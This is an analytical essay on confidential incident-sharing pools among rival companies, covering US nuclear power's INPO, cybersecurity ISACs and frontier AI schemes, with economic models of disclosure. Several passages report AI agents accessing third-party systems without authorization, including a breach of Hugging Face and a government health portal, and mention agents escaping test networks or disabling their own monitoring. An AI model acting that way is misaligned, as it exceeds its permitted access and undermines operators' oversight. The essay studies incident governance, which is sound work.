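# Confidential incident sharing among competitors, from nuclear power to frontier AI

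## The problem that confidential sharing is meant to solve

In confidential incident sharing, companies that run a hazardous technology tell one another about failures they would not announce publicly. The practice exists in US nuclear power, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banking and energy, and, since 2025, among the companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. It is meant to spread lessons that would otherwise stay inside one company, but it could also give companies a respectable way to withhold news that the public ought to have.

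When engineers at one company find that a safeguard has failed, the same safeguard may be failing at rivals that run similar equipment or train similar models by similar methods. A prompt warning could spare another company an accident, but it could also harm the company that gives it. A candid report sets out what broke, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which precautions fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that these details are as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor as they are to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Candor can also damage a company's reputation. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that companies use in-house, developers may hold back stress-test results that point to weak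 safeguards.

If four companies share a fault and only one announces it, it looks to customers, investors and officials as if only that company has it. The first-discloser penalty is the loss a company bears by revealing a failure while rivals with the same failure stay silent. Some of this loss depends on the rivals' silence, since customers would have little reason to switch if all four companies disclosed the fault on the same day. But an injured person can sue a company whatever its rivals do. Keeping the news from customers can therefore remove the unfavorable comparison while leaving much of the legal risk in place. To limit that risk, companies usually want a safe harbor, a legal promise that information given in good faith will not count against the company that gave it, within stated limits.

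CNA reported that AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 "often weeks or months after they occurred". The delays may reflect a penalty for disclosure, but companies may also have been slow to notice the incidents.

In ordinary use, an incident is an event in which a system does harm or breaks a limit that its operator set, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In October 2026 three US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined both terms for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own through software tools. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI) defines a control incident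 as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It need not affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and look for the primary cause elsewhere. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. So if an agent switches off its own monitoring inside a closed test network and harms nobody, the agencies could well count it as an incident, while an engineer in another industry might log it as a near miss.

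Near misses matter because they are more common than accidents and can reveal a weakness that repeatedly comes close to causing one. But a single company sees few of them. If a fault causes a close call once every two years at each of six companies, the six together would see three cases a year. One company alone would wait four years for its second case and might attribute the first to chance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, describes AI today as a field where each developer has deep data on its own systems' failures but nobody has broad data. Academic and nonprofit databases do cover many companies, but they rely on public information, which is biased and lacks detail.

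In a confidential pool, member companies report incidents to one another, or to a shared body, on condition that outsiders do not see the reports. The US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to promote safety and reliability, according to INPO. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which date back to a 1998 presidential directive, are member bodies that collect and analyze information about threats and share it within one sector (National Council of ISACs, *About ISACs*). The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that leading AI developers support. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety-relevant information (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE)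 is a draft scheme for confidential reporting of AI incidents and near misses. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a technology coalition, opened it for comment in August 2026 through the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

Confidentiality makes reporting an incident less risky, but it does not give companies a reason to report. A member that files a report uses its engineers' time and still takes some risk, while most of the benefit goes to the other members. Each member therefore does best by free riding, which means reading every report and filing few. Economists and lawyers also use the term for a different problem. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), free riders are firms that take fewer precautions and benefit from the reputation their industry gains from competitors' higher standards. A company could free ride in both ways at once. Insurers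 sometimes withhold information too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers host shared AI incident data, but acknowledges that they have historically kept data to themselves when they thought it gave them an edge in pricing a new product.

The usual way to make contributing safer is to de-identify reports by removing whatever shows which company or person they came from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymizing and aggregating incident data an "eminently solvable engineering problem". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which argues for an AI ISAC, is more cautious and lists anonymization, aggregation and access controls as methods that stakeholders could develop. That caution seems right for frontier AI. The FMF has piloted its sharing among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a group that small, the product, the training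 method or the date may well reveal which company wrote a report that is detailed enough to be useful.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The FMF's May 2026 brief uses four dimensions to distinguish "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people often use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
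| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once the company has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by the authority | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

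When an AI agent escapes from a test network, the company's security team responds by cutting its access, saving the logs and calling the owner of the system the agent reached. If the event meets a legal definition, the company also reports it to the authority named in the law by the deadline. Sharing happens when the company's engineers explain the weakness to engineers at other companies. It can also happen without an incident, for instance when a developer learns of a new way to get around a model's safeguards and tells other developers.

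A confidential pool falls under sharing, although the categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. The SAFE draft would require members to send the exchange an initial confidential report within four business days. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that would trigger this deadline: an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Defined triggers and deadlines are typical of incident reporting, but these reports would go to an industry exchange, which government agencies would attend only as "non-controlling observers". The scheme resembles a legal duty to report, although no law backs it and it has no formal safe harbor.

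The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It therefore recommends that taking part in a sharing forum should not by itself trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would then rationally limit what they share. It also recommends that near misses and other lesser events generally go through voluntary channels, since broad mandatory definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones. In slides prepared for a NIST workshop two days after the brief, the Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

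By contrast, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, because an incident can reveal an important safety failure and still fall below the legal threshold. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the related point that near misses may not trigger existing requirements but hold lessons that should not stay with one company or country (*Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, The Straits Times).

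The FMF represents the companies that a wider duty would cover, which is a reason to read its advice with some care. Its point about volume is still fair, because an authority that cannot read its reports learns nothing from them. The two positions differ mostly on a factual question, which is whether companies share their near misses through voluntary channels. If they do, a legal duty adds paperwork and perhaps some oversight. If they do not, nobody outside the company hears of the near misses unless reporting is required. The US government has not settled the matter. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the findings of the same workshop, lists incident information sharing among the activities for future work.

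### Four audiences

Rivals, the regulator, the people affected and the public need different information about an incident. Rivals need the technical cause, in enough detail to look for it in their own systems. The regulator needs to know whether the company broke a rule and whether the danger extends beyond that company. The people affected, who may be customers, patients or the owners of a computer that an AI agent broke into, need to know quickly what happened to them, but the full explanation can wait. The public needs enough information to judge the company and the rules that govern it.

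The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has separate practices for affected parties, government and the public, but none for competitors. The closest it comes, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is advice to share lessons along the value chain, meaning with model developers and the firms that supply evaluation and infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the SAFE draft sets deadlines of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days for notifying the exchange, and 30 days for a preliminary public report. The last is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", an exception wide enough that a cautious legal department might use it often.

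Reporting an incident to one regulator does not automatically inform other regulators or competing developers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities, while California officials said that the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry, so notifying the EU does not by itself warn a rival with the same weakness.

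The people affected by an incident can also know more about it than the public does. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its past records and found that an agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10. For incidents found in this review, OpenAI lets each affected organization decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes a general account. A victim may reasonably not want to advertise a weakness in its defenses, but under this policy it can be fully informed while the public gets only an account without names. Governments also disagree about when they should be told. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that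 some want a deep analysis before they hear anything and others want to know at once.

Public disclosure may be of little use to rivals. A company that publishes only a high-level summary limits the damage to its reputation, but the summary may leave out details that an engineer elsewhere would need. A report to rivals in a pool does not count as a report to the regulator, and the FMF does not want it to.

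### Three questions for the evidence

The case for confidential pools rests on the prediction that companies will disclose more when fewer people will see the information. Three questions test this prediction, whether the evidence comes from an economic model, an audit or a court case.

The number of reports cannot show whether the pool brings out failures that nobody outside the company would otherwise have heard of. The number may rise because members have become more candid or because they are having more failures, and some reports may concern events that the company was already legally required to disclose or that a victim had already made public.

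Another question is whether the lessons change what members do. A company can read a warning about a rival's safeguard and leave its own unchanged, particularly if the repair is expensive and nobody checks. The evidence therefore has to show changes in equipment or procedures, or fewer repeats of the same failure, and not only that reports circulate. A pool might do well on the first question and badly on this one.

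Whether confidential sharing leaves the public less informed depends on what the public would have learned without the pool, which may have been very little. The public loses nothing if the company would have kept silent, but it does lose something if the company would have announced the incident, or if lawmakers would have required reporting had the pool not reassured them. GovAI notes that the public learned of the AI incidents of 2026 through independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies that their agents had breached. Several of these sources depend on somebody outside the developer noticing the incident. The effect of confidential sharing may therefore differ between a near miss on a company's own network, which outsiders would seldom hear of anyway, and an incident with an outside victim, who is free to talk about it unless a contract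 or settlement prevents that.

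## Economic models of when rivals disclose, share or stay silent

The first-discloser penalty lasts only as long as outsiders think well of companies that say nothing. If customers assumed that every silent company had the same fault, a company would not put itself at a disadvantage by admitting its own. In the early 1980s, economists studied a version of this problem in which sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Their early models implied that sellers would not stay silent.

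### Why silence should unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have done better by promising at least three. By the same reasoning, a buyer who is promised at least six apples can conclude that there are exactly six. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, he does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors.

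Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers know that the company knows its own value. If every company kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 50, so companies worth more than 50 would gain by proving it. Once they had done so, the silent ones would be worth 25 on average, which would give those worth more than 25 a reason to speak. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until buyers value a silent company at zero.

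Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Since the salesman can always reveal everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer less optimistic than the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives cannot be too optimistic on average. Every report must therefore leave the buyer exactly as optimistic as the full data would, so the salesman hides nothing that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

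If this held everywhere, a law that compels disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, the comparison that interested Grossman. But it holds only if statements are easy to make and to check, and buyers know that the seller has the information. A count of apples meets these conditions, but an explanation of why a complex safeguard failed often does not. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain his research on ulcers to a patient only by teaching the patient years of medicine. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and finds that the salesman then reports the most favorable ones. His main result requires that the buyer can detect concealment, and he does not explore the case where the buyer cannot.

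### When silence lasts

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. One explanation is that a manager with no news cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell him from a manager who is hiding something. If only half the companies in the example above knew their own value, buyers would pay about 41 for a silent company, and every informed company worth less than that would keep quiet and sell at the same price as the uninformed ones. If nine in ten knew their value, the price of a silent company would fall to about 24, and a smaller share of the informed companies would stay silent.

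Incidents fit this case well, because a company that has had none usually can't prove it. Suppose that one company in ten had a serious failure last year, and that customers value a company 10 less if they know it had one. If every company keeps quiet, customers mark each one down by 1. A company that admits its failure is marked down by 10, which is 9 more than its silent rivals. The gap narrows as customers come to believe that such failures are common. If they thought nine companies in ten had had one, they would mark silent companies down by 9, and a company that admitted its failure would do only 1 worse. Evidence that a particular company has found a problem has a similar effect, because customers can no longer assume it is silent because it knows of none.

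In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, companies stay silent because disclosure is costly. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2017) notes that companies rarely disclose everything in capital markets, and cites Verrecchia's result that partial disclosure can be the best policy when publication would help competitors. Suppose again that all companies know their own value and buyers know that they do, but that publishing costs 10. Companies worth less than 20 then keep quiet and sell for 10, their average value. A company worth exactly 20 is indifferent, since publishing would also leave it with 10. If publishing costs 20, the cutoff rises to 40.

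Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a later result of Verrecchia's that the cutoff also depends on how precise the information is. The cutoff is lower for more precise information, because withholding it hurts the company more. A company may therefore find it easier to withhold early, vague signs of a failure than a finished investigation. Christina Zhu, in slides on the 1983 model, adds that the cost of disclosure could fall over time, which may help explain why companies delay reporting accounting figures. A similar effect may explain why AI companies took weeks or months to disclose incidents in 2026, since a report does less damage once the company has repaired the fault.

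In both models, the companies with the worst news keep quiet, so a public record that depends on voluntary disclosure makes companies look better than they are. A confidential pool can reduce the cost of disclosure, which causes the silence in one model. In the other, the cause is doubt over which companies have something to report, and a pool does much less about that because its members may have the same doubt about one another.

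### Two models of sharing between rivals

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, had the ISACs in mind when they wrote their model. Two firms each choose how much to spend on security, and each passes on a fraction of what it learns to the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Firm 1 tries to minimize the sum of its expected losses from a breach and its spending:

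p(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending, θ₂ is the fraction that firm 2 shares, L₁ is what a breach would cost firm 1, and p is the probability of a breach. Firm 2's spending helps firm 1 only through the part that firm 2 shares.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two identical firms would each spend 10 without sharing, and each then shares half of its information. Each cuts its spending by a third, to 10/(1 + 0.5), or about 6.7, and receives the equivalent of 3.3 from the other, so its protection stays the same.

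In other versions, sharing can either raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues give an example, with a possible loss of 100, in which a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its probability of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the increase in its expected loss. The model counts only the firms' own costs, so it does not show whether customers are better off.

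All of this assumes that the sharing body can make the firms share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when each firm decides for itself, both share nothing, even though the model leaves out embarrassment and legal risk. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 spends less on its own security and so has less useful information to pass back. This is a fairly weak motive for silence, because a firm whose partner shares nothing has no incoming information to lose and is indifferent to sharing. But even a small cost of reporting would then tip it toward silence, and Gordon and colleagues note that firms also worry about their reputations and about helping competitors. They deliberately left out the case where a firm profits from its rival's breach, which would be another reason to stay silent.

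One proposed remedy is to charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses they would expect under ideal sharing. A firm would then pay for any losses its silence caused the others. The sharing body would have to verify every member's losses and know how spending affects each member's risk, and members have good reasons to hide both.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, bring in competition for customers. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

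B₁ = t₁ − k·t₂ + m·t₂s₂ − g(s₁, s₂)

where t is a firm's investment and s is how much it shares, from 0 to 1. Firm 1 gains customers by investing in security and loses some when its rival invests. The term with m is a spillover, because customers have more confidence in firm 1 when it can learn from its rival. The last term, g, is the cost of leaks. It rises with firm 1's own sharing and falls with its rival's, since some customers switch to firm 1 when they are more likely to hear bad news about firm 2.

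Under these assumptions, both firms voluntarily share some information but never all of it. When firm 1 shares more, its rival's product becomes more attractive, the rival raises its price, and firm 1 can then raise its own. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because sharing softens price competition. Larger firms also share more, and sharing by one firm encourages sharing by the other.

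These results depend heavily on how customers react. If sharing made customers less willing to buy (a negative m), neither firm would share anything. The model also assumes that a firm's first small amount of sharing gains it more through higher demand than it loses through leaks, so part of the conclusion is built into the premises. One of the paper's examples is the information technology sector's ISAC, where members such as Symantec sell security products that pooled knowledge can improve. It is less clear that a bank or an AI developer would win customers by exchanging failure reports with its rivals.

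Free riding returns when the cost of security grows with sales. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost per unit, the rival cuts its price, and both firms respond by sharing less. Even in the favorable case, firms acting alone share less than a body that maximized the industry's profits would choose, and that body would choose less sharing than is best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favor coordination on security, but warn that firms could also use it to fix prices.

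### A worked example with five firms

The following example uses invented figures and ignores prices and security spending to focus on the choice between reporting an incident and staying silent. Five firms (n = 5) have one incident each. A report is worth b = 4 to each rival that receives it, and a firm that discloses its incident publicly bears a penalty of P = 10. Disclosure gives the four rivals a total of 16, so the industry as a whole gains, but the disclosing firm is 10 worse off, so no firm discloses.

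The firms now set up a pool. Writing a report costs c = 1, and with probability q = 0.1 the report leaks and the firm bears the public penalty. The expected cost of reporting falls from 10 to 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If all five firms report, each receives 16 and pays 2, a net gain of 14. But a firm that stays silent while the other four report receives 16 and pays nothing. Staying silent leaves a firm 2 better off whatever the others do, and if all five firms reason this way, the pool stays empty.

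Suppose that the pool catches a silent member with probability d and excludes it before it sees the other reports. A silent firm can then expect only 16(1 − d), and reporting pays if

d(n − 1)b > c + qP

With these figures the condition is 16d > 2, so the pool must catch more than one in eight silent members (d > 0.125).

Confidentiality affects only the right-hand side. If half of all reports leaked, the cost of reporting would be 6 and d would have to exceed 0.375. If none leaked, the cost would be 1 and d would still have to exceed 0.0625. So confidentiality makes policing easier, but even in a pool that never leaked, members would have a reason to read others' reports without submitting their own if there were no means of detection.

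A firm loses more by exclusion when more of the other members report. With only two other contributors, d must exceed 0.25 for the firm to report, and with one it must exceed 0.5. If nobody else contributes, the firm loses nothing by exclusion, so no value of d is high enough to make it report. The same rules can therefore lead to all members reporting or none, and the outcome may depend heavily on whether the first members start reporting together. The example covers only a single round. If exclusion lasted for years, a firm would have more to lose and a lower d would be enough.

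King and colleagues studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program and conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. But *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which follows chemical firms over ten years, finds a pattern consistent with firms taking part to sustain an institution that benefits the whole industry, rather than for rewards reserved for participants. Some firms may therefore contribute even where the inequality predicts they would not.

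Hidden incidents are also hard to detect. Like the investors in Dye's model, the other members cannot tell whether a member that files no reports had no incidents or hid them. The pool needs other evidence, such as plant inspections, complaints from victims, or an unusual gap between one member's reports and those of similar firms. De-identifying reports reduces the damage from a leak, but it makes free riding easier unless someone at the pool still knows who filed each one.

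### What the public gains and loses

The example so far counts only the firms' gains. To see the effect on everyone else, suppose the five firms have 20 incidents in a year (the figures are again invented). Announcing an incident costs a firm 10, as before. Hiding one costs nothing unless it comes out, and then the firm loses 20 because customers and officials punish the concealment as well as the failure. A firm therefore announces an incident when it thinks outsiders have more than a 50% chance of finding out.

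With a pool, a firm whose hidden incident comes out can reply that it reported it through the industry's own channel. Suppose this reduces the firm's loss from 20 to 12.5. The firm now announces an incident only if the chance of discovery is above 0.8. Suppose also that the pool polices its members well enough that they report everything to it.

| Kind of incident | Number | Chance that outsiders find out | Firms announce, without a pool | Firms announce, with a pool | Members know of, with a pool |
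|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call on a firm's own network | 12 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Failure that some customers noticed | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Break-in with an outside victim | 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | | 8 | 4 | 20 |

Without the pool, members would know only of the 8 announced incidents, their own, and any that leaked out. With it, they would know of all 20, but firms would announce only 4 publicly instead of 8. Outsiders would on average discover two or three of the four newly withheld failures, so the public would hear of those late and miss the other one or two.

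Only the middle group, the four failures that some customers noticed, drops out of public view, because outsiders accept a report to the pool as a partial excuse for not telling them. If customers, courts and regulators punished concealment just as harshly when a firm had told its rivals, firms would still announce all 8 incidents, and the pool would add to what members know without reducing what the public learns. If they accepted the excuse so fully that being found out hurt a firm no more than announcing the incident, firms would announce nothing voluntarily. A law that required disclosure regardless of what a firm had told the pool would keep the middle group public. A rule that members must publish after a fixed delay, like the one in the SAFE draft, would also do so as long as firms did not overuse its exceptions.

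Membership in a safety body could also lead customers to stop assuming the worst when a company stays silent, an effect the table leaves out. That would weaken the skepticism that Grossman's and Milgrom's results depend on. Membership may reassure lawmakers too.

Fewer announcements would still leave customers safer if the 12 close calls taught members enough to prevent a break-in. But customers would have less information for choosing between companies or judging the officials who oversee those companies.

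### Shared reputation

Whether a firm wants its rivals to disclose bad news depends on how that news affects the firm. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the news helps because the rivals' customers switch to the firm. Gordon and colleagues assume that it has no effect. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, consider the case where it hurts. They argue that when one firm's action can harm the others, the firms share a kind of commons, and the need to protect it can lead them to set up a body to regulate themselves. They found that in the US chemical industry, the harm accidents did to other firms grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry formed such a body.

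Which effect dominates probably depends on what outsiders blame. If they blame an accident on one firm's carelessness, they can take their business to its rivals. If they blame the technology, or cannot tell the firms apart, they may turn against the whole industry, and stricter rules may follow for every firm.

Shared reputation gives firms a reason to police one another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an accident at one of the five firms costs each of the other four firms 5. Together they would lose 20, so it would be worth spending up to 2 on an inspection that cut the probability of the accident by 10 percentage points. A firm harmed only by its own accidents would have no reason to pay for inspecting a rival's plant.

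A confidential pool also gives its members a shared reason to keep incidents from the public. In the first example, the four rivals welcomed public disclosure because they received the lesson and only the discloser bore a cost. Suppose instead that news of a close call costs each of them 3. A public announcement now costs the industry 22 (10 for the discloser and 12 for the others) and yields lessons worth 16. A confidential report yields the same lessons for an expected cost of about 2, or a little more if a leak would also hurt the other members. The other members would therefore prefer that the incident stay within the pool, and a pool that can exclude a member for hiding an incident from the group can also exclude one for disclosing it publicly.

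These motives apply to different events. Firms cannot hide an explosion that damages a nearby town, so they can protect the industry's reputation only by preventing it. They can hide a near miss in a control room, so the same concern for reputation favors sharing it only within the pool.

Shared reputation also makes exclusion a less credible threat. An excluded firm no longer receives the pool's warnings, which makes it more likely to have an accident, and the public would hold that accident against the members too. Members might reasonably keep a free rider in the pool, so a pool in such an industry needs a milder penalty that they would be willing to use.

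## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a case study

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, that was still working up to full power. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both plants, which Devanney's *A Little Background* describes as nearly identical.

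In a reactor of this type, water circulates through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer maintains the pressure, and a relief valve on top of it should open briefly if the pressure climbs too high. In both events the plant lost the separate supply of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The pressure rose, and the valve opened but failed to close, so reactor water escaped through it. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. At Davis-Besse the reactor was running at about 9 percent of full power, and the operators found the open valve after some 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island the reactor was close to full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the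 leak.

In November 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, proposed that the company warn its customers against turning off the emergency pumps too early, but a colleague disagreed. In February 1978, Bert Dunn argued in a memorandum that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. Other managers had technical doubts about the advice, and the company had still not settled the question when the Three Mile Island accident began on March 28, 1979.

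A member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, later asked his staff whether the information could have prevented the accident. Harold Denton, the head of the reactor office, replied in January 1980 that a report as explicit as Dunn's would have led the NRC to alert the plants and require a caution in their procedures (Denton, 1980, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*). He said this might have prevented the accident or made it less severe, but he called his answer highly subjective and noted that the staff had paid little attention to operating procedures before the accident. The warning would not have corrected other mistakes at Three Mile Island, such as the closed valves on the backup water supply.

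The NRC would have given high priority to a warning in a formal report from the manufacturer or a utility, but much less to the same facts from an unendorsed source. In an earlier draft, the staff thought the slower review would have come too late. In the final version, Denton was more hopeful, writing that clear information from any source a year ahead would probably have been enough.

In the models in the previous section, companies stay silent because of what they would lose by speaking. Babcock & Wilcox may have had commercial reasons to avoid alarming its customers, but a disagreement between engineers and a slow chain of memoranda are enough to explain what happened. A promise of confidentiality would not have settled the disagreement. The industry had no one whose job was to read such reports, decide which ones mattered and make sure every plant with the same equipment acted on them.

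### From the Kemeny Commission to INPO

President Carter appointed a commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It recommended that the industry set its own standards for management and operating practice and arrange independent evaluations of how well each plant met them. It also called for a systematic review of operating experience at all plants and a network to share the results quickly with everyone affected. The utilities had already announced plans for an institute, which the commission mentioned as a possible evaluator. INPO began work in Atlanta that December, and every US utility with a nuclear plant joined.

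The NRC was building its own system at the same time. According to *Task I.E*, the NRC's record of what became of the measures planned after the accident, the agency set up an interim office to analyze operating data in October 1979. It also considered requiring plants to take part in a national database of equipment failures, which was then voluntary. In 1981 the commissioners instead endorsed INPO's plan to run and pay for the database, and INPO had taken it over by January 1982. NRC staff took part in the users' group, and the agency's data office reported to the commissioners twice a year on how well INPO was managing the database.

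The NRC kept and revised its mandatory reporting system alongside this voluntary one. In July 1983 it published a rule setting out which events a plant must report to the agency, and those reports are public. The NRC and INPO also shared the results of their analyses under an agreement they first signed in June 1981, and NRC staff routinely sent INPO the incident reports they received from other countries.

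INPO never had to uncover every serious failure, because the law already required plants to report many of them. Its pool added equipment data that the law did not require, a second analysis of events that plants had already reported, and judgments about management that nobody would have put in a public filing. The regulator knew the pool existed, had seats in its working groups, and could have made participation compulsory if the utilities had neglected it.

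### From an event to a change at another plant

When a valve in a backup cooling system fails during a test, the plant enters the failure in INPO's database and, if the event meets the legal threshold for reporting, also files a report with the NRC. INPO's analysts read the reports from all plants and look for recurring failures and events that could have been serious in other circumstances. They may call the plant for details or compare the case with similar ones from abroad. Most reports stay in the database, where engineers at other plants can search for them.

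When the analysts judge that an event has a lesson for others, INPO sends a notice to every plant. For many years there were two grades of notice. The lower, a significant event report, described what had happened, and the higher, a significant operating experience report, also made recommendations. INPO now numbers its event reports by level, and level 1 requires the most urgent response. US plants received a level 1 report within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. For each notice, a plant has to work out whether it has the same weakness, decide what to change and record what it did.

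The grades address a problem that the Frontier Model Forum raises about mandatory reporting, which is that serious reports get lost among many trivial ones. INPO can collect reports broadly because it does not ask every plant to act on all of them. But this system depends heavily on the analysts' judgment. If they mistake a serious failure for a minor one, they might give it a low grade or none, much as Kelly's first warning failed to persuade his colleague.

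INPO then checks whether the plants followed the recommendations. Usually about every two years, a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. The team watches work in progress, questions staff and compares what it sees with written performance objectives. Field notes from a December 1985 evaluation at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, show how this works. Austin (1988), president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned the plant, later sent the notes to the NRC.

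One objective was for managers and supervisors to monitor station activities to improve performance. The team found that they were not involved enough in day-to-day monitoring and coaching, and recommended that they observe work frequently and follow up on problems. The notes also cite a 1984 finding under the same number, so the weakness had persisted. The team also found lax operating practices. It cited a guideline published by INPO and advised the company to set standards, explain them to workers and hold people to them.

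An event a few months later showed why mailing a notice is not enough. On March 18, 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. In April, INPO's president, Zack Pate, met privately with the company's two top executives and raised both the event and their operators' lack of training on similar earlier events at other plants. The industry already had the lesson, but the company had not taught it to its operators, and counting the notices sent would not have revealed that failure.

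### Why utilities comply

INPO has no legal power to fine a utility or close a plant. Its influence comes partly from its visiting evaluators, who have run control rooms and maintenance shops themselves, which makes it harder for a plant manager to dismiss their criticism as coming from outsiders. The evaluators also take ideas back to their own plants. These can include practical lessons that would never appear in an incident report, such as how another crew organizes a shift change.

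Each evaluation ends with a meeting with the utility's chief executive and a rating from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not make the ratings public, but at an annual meeting of chief executives, its president has shown each utility's latest rating by name. Customers and investors therefore cannot compare utilities by rating, a comparison that causes much of the first-discloser penalty. Executives are instead compared by peers who understand the ratings and whose opinions they value.

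This comparison also gives the better performers a reason to press the weaker ones. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, comes from the idea that an accident at one plant would threaten all of them. Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation" and devotes a chapter to communal pressure. The economic reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of shared reputation, where four firms gained by inspecting the fifth.

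Devanney gives more weight to money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at one plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance. In his view, the utilities understood only after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring one another, and set up INPO in response. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a commentator with a low opinion of the NRC, and his explanation is hard to test because the accident also threatened the utilities with stricter regulation and the loss of public consent. Claims from the public after the accident stayed within the plant's own liability coverage, so the other owners did not have to pay, though the fear of paying for a future accident could still have motivated them.

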